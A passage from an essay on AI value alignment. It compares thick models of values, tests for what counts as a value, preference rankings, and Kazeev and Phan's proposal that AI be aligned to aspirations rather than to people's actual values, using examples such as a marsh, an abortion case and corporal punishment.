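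Reasons also let people argue. If one group ranks free speech above protection from harmful speech and another does the reverse, a system that records only rankings will treat this as a difference of taste. Edelman and colleagues point out that both sides have reasons, which they can discuss and perhaps reconcile. Sagoff made a similar complaint about putting a price on a citizen's judgment.

Edelman and colleagues also think it isn't enough to write values down in ordinary language. An AI told to be helpful still has to decide whether to give a student the answers to a take-home exam, refuse, or explain the ideas and leave the answers to her. This criticism applies to AI constitutions in general, though less to one that explains its reasons at length. Edelman and colleagues admit that their own thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

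### Which values a thick model lets in

A thick model is meant to keep out slogans, fads and addictions, so it needs a test of what counts as a value. The tests Edelman and colleagues describe could exclude some of the values this kind of model seems best suited to protect.

One test accepts only standards of choice that are "constitutive of living well". Its developers had a language model interview people about hard cases, such as how ChatGPT should advise a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. They wanted to avoid blanket statements like "follow Biblical teachings", so they had the model ask people what they would pay attention to when choosing their words. A person might pay attention to whether the words were kind or supportive.

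This may be a good way to find out what value a slogan expresses. But a believer who says "follow Biblical teachings" may mean exactly that. He may think the girl should obey God because God has a right to be obeyed, whether or not obedience is part of living well. Similarly, for the woman's concern for her marsh to count, she would have to explain how caring about it helps to make her own life a good one, when all she wanted was for the marsh to survive. The test counts her values only if they are connected with living well, though it doesn't reduce them to welfare.

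Other tests would suit other values. One is whether people can justify a principle to each other with reasons nobody could reasonably reject. Concern for the wrongly convicted should pass easily, but a duty to repair a shrine may not, since people outside the faith can reasonably reject the revelation behind it. Another test is whether a community actually practises a norm. That would admit many religious duties, but not one person's love of a marsh that nobody else has heard of.

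A preference ranking is much less selective. If someone cares about a marsh, the ranking doesn't record why, but it would count the marsh without requiring a justification. A sensible compromise might be to use people's reasons to interpret what they want and predict what they would say about new options, without requiring a particular kind of reason for a value to count.

### Values that might be better not followed

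All these proposals give people's actual values some authority. Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* that this is a mistake. They cite a UNICEF estimate that about 80% of children aged 2 to 14 suffer violent discipline in a given month, and they calculate that well over two billion adults live in countries where most people reject homosexuality. They also point out that people in much of the Middle East commonly get jobs through personal connections. They argue that an AI that faithfully represented everyone would help to keep such practices going, and that including more groups would offer a choice of biases rather than cure them.

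Kazeev and Phan propose a minimum standard that no user or culture could override. An AI should aim for competence, which means solving the user's actual problem, using only accurate, honest and lawful means. Beyond that, it should adapt to what people value. They count growth versus conservation among the disagreements in which neither side is simply wrong, so their AI could help the woman save her marsh, but not by bribing an official.

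The floor of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness deals well with bribery and falsehood, but less well with cruelty. Hitting children at home is legal in more than 130 jurisdictions. An honest, accurate assistant would tell a parent that hitting children harms them. A parent who accepted this but still thought his faith required it would have made no factual mistake for the assistant to correct. Kazeev and Phan could answer that a competent assistant would judge its advice by the child's health. But they also say that the user's goal determines how to measure success, and that choosing between contested goals is a legitimate value tradeoff. To rule out hitting, they need a moral judgment about children that the floor doesn't supply.

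I think the best reply to their objection is that nearly all their worst examples are about what people want done to somebody else. The parent wants to hit his child, and the majority wants to punish a minority. These are reasons to limit the power that one person's values have over another person's life, as Dworkin and Carlsmith both suggest in different ways, but not to disregard what a woman wants to do with her own savings or to distrust her wish to protect a marsh.

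An assistant could follow this reply by giving a user's values great weight in decisions about her own affairs, and much less in decisions about how others may live. Some cases would still be difficult, such as a father who wants help raising his daughter in a strict faith. Tan and colleagues would leave these to standards that everyone affected has agreed on. Kazeev and Phan object that if the people negotiating hold bad enough values, they may endorse those values in the agreement. This danger seems serious if fathers negotiate on behalf of their daughters, and smaller if the daughters, or people who were once in their position, can refuse to agree.
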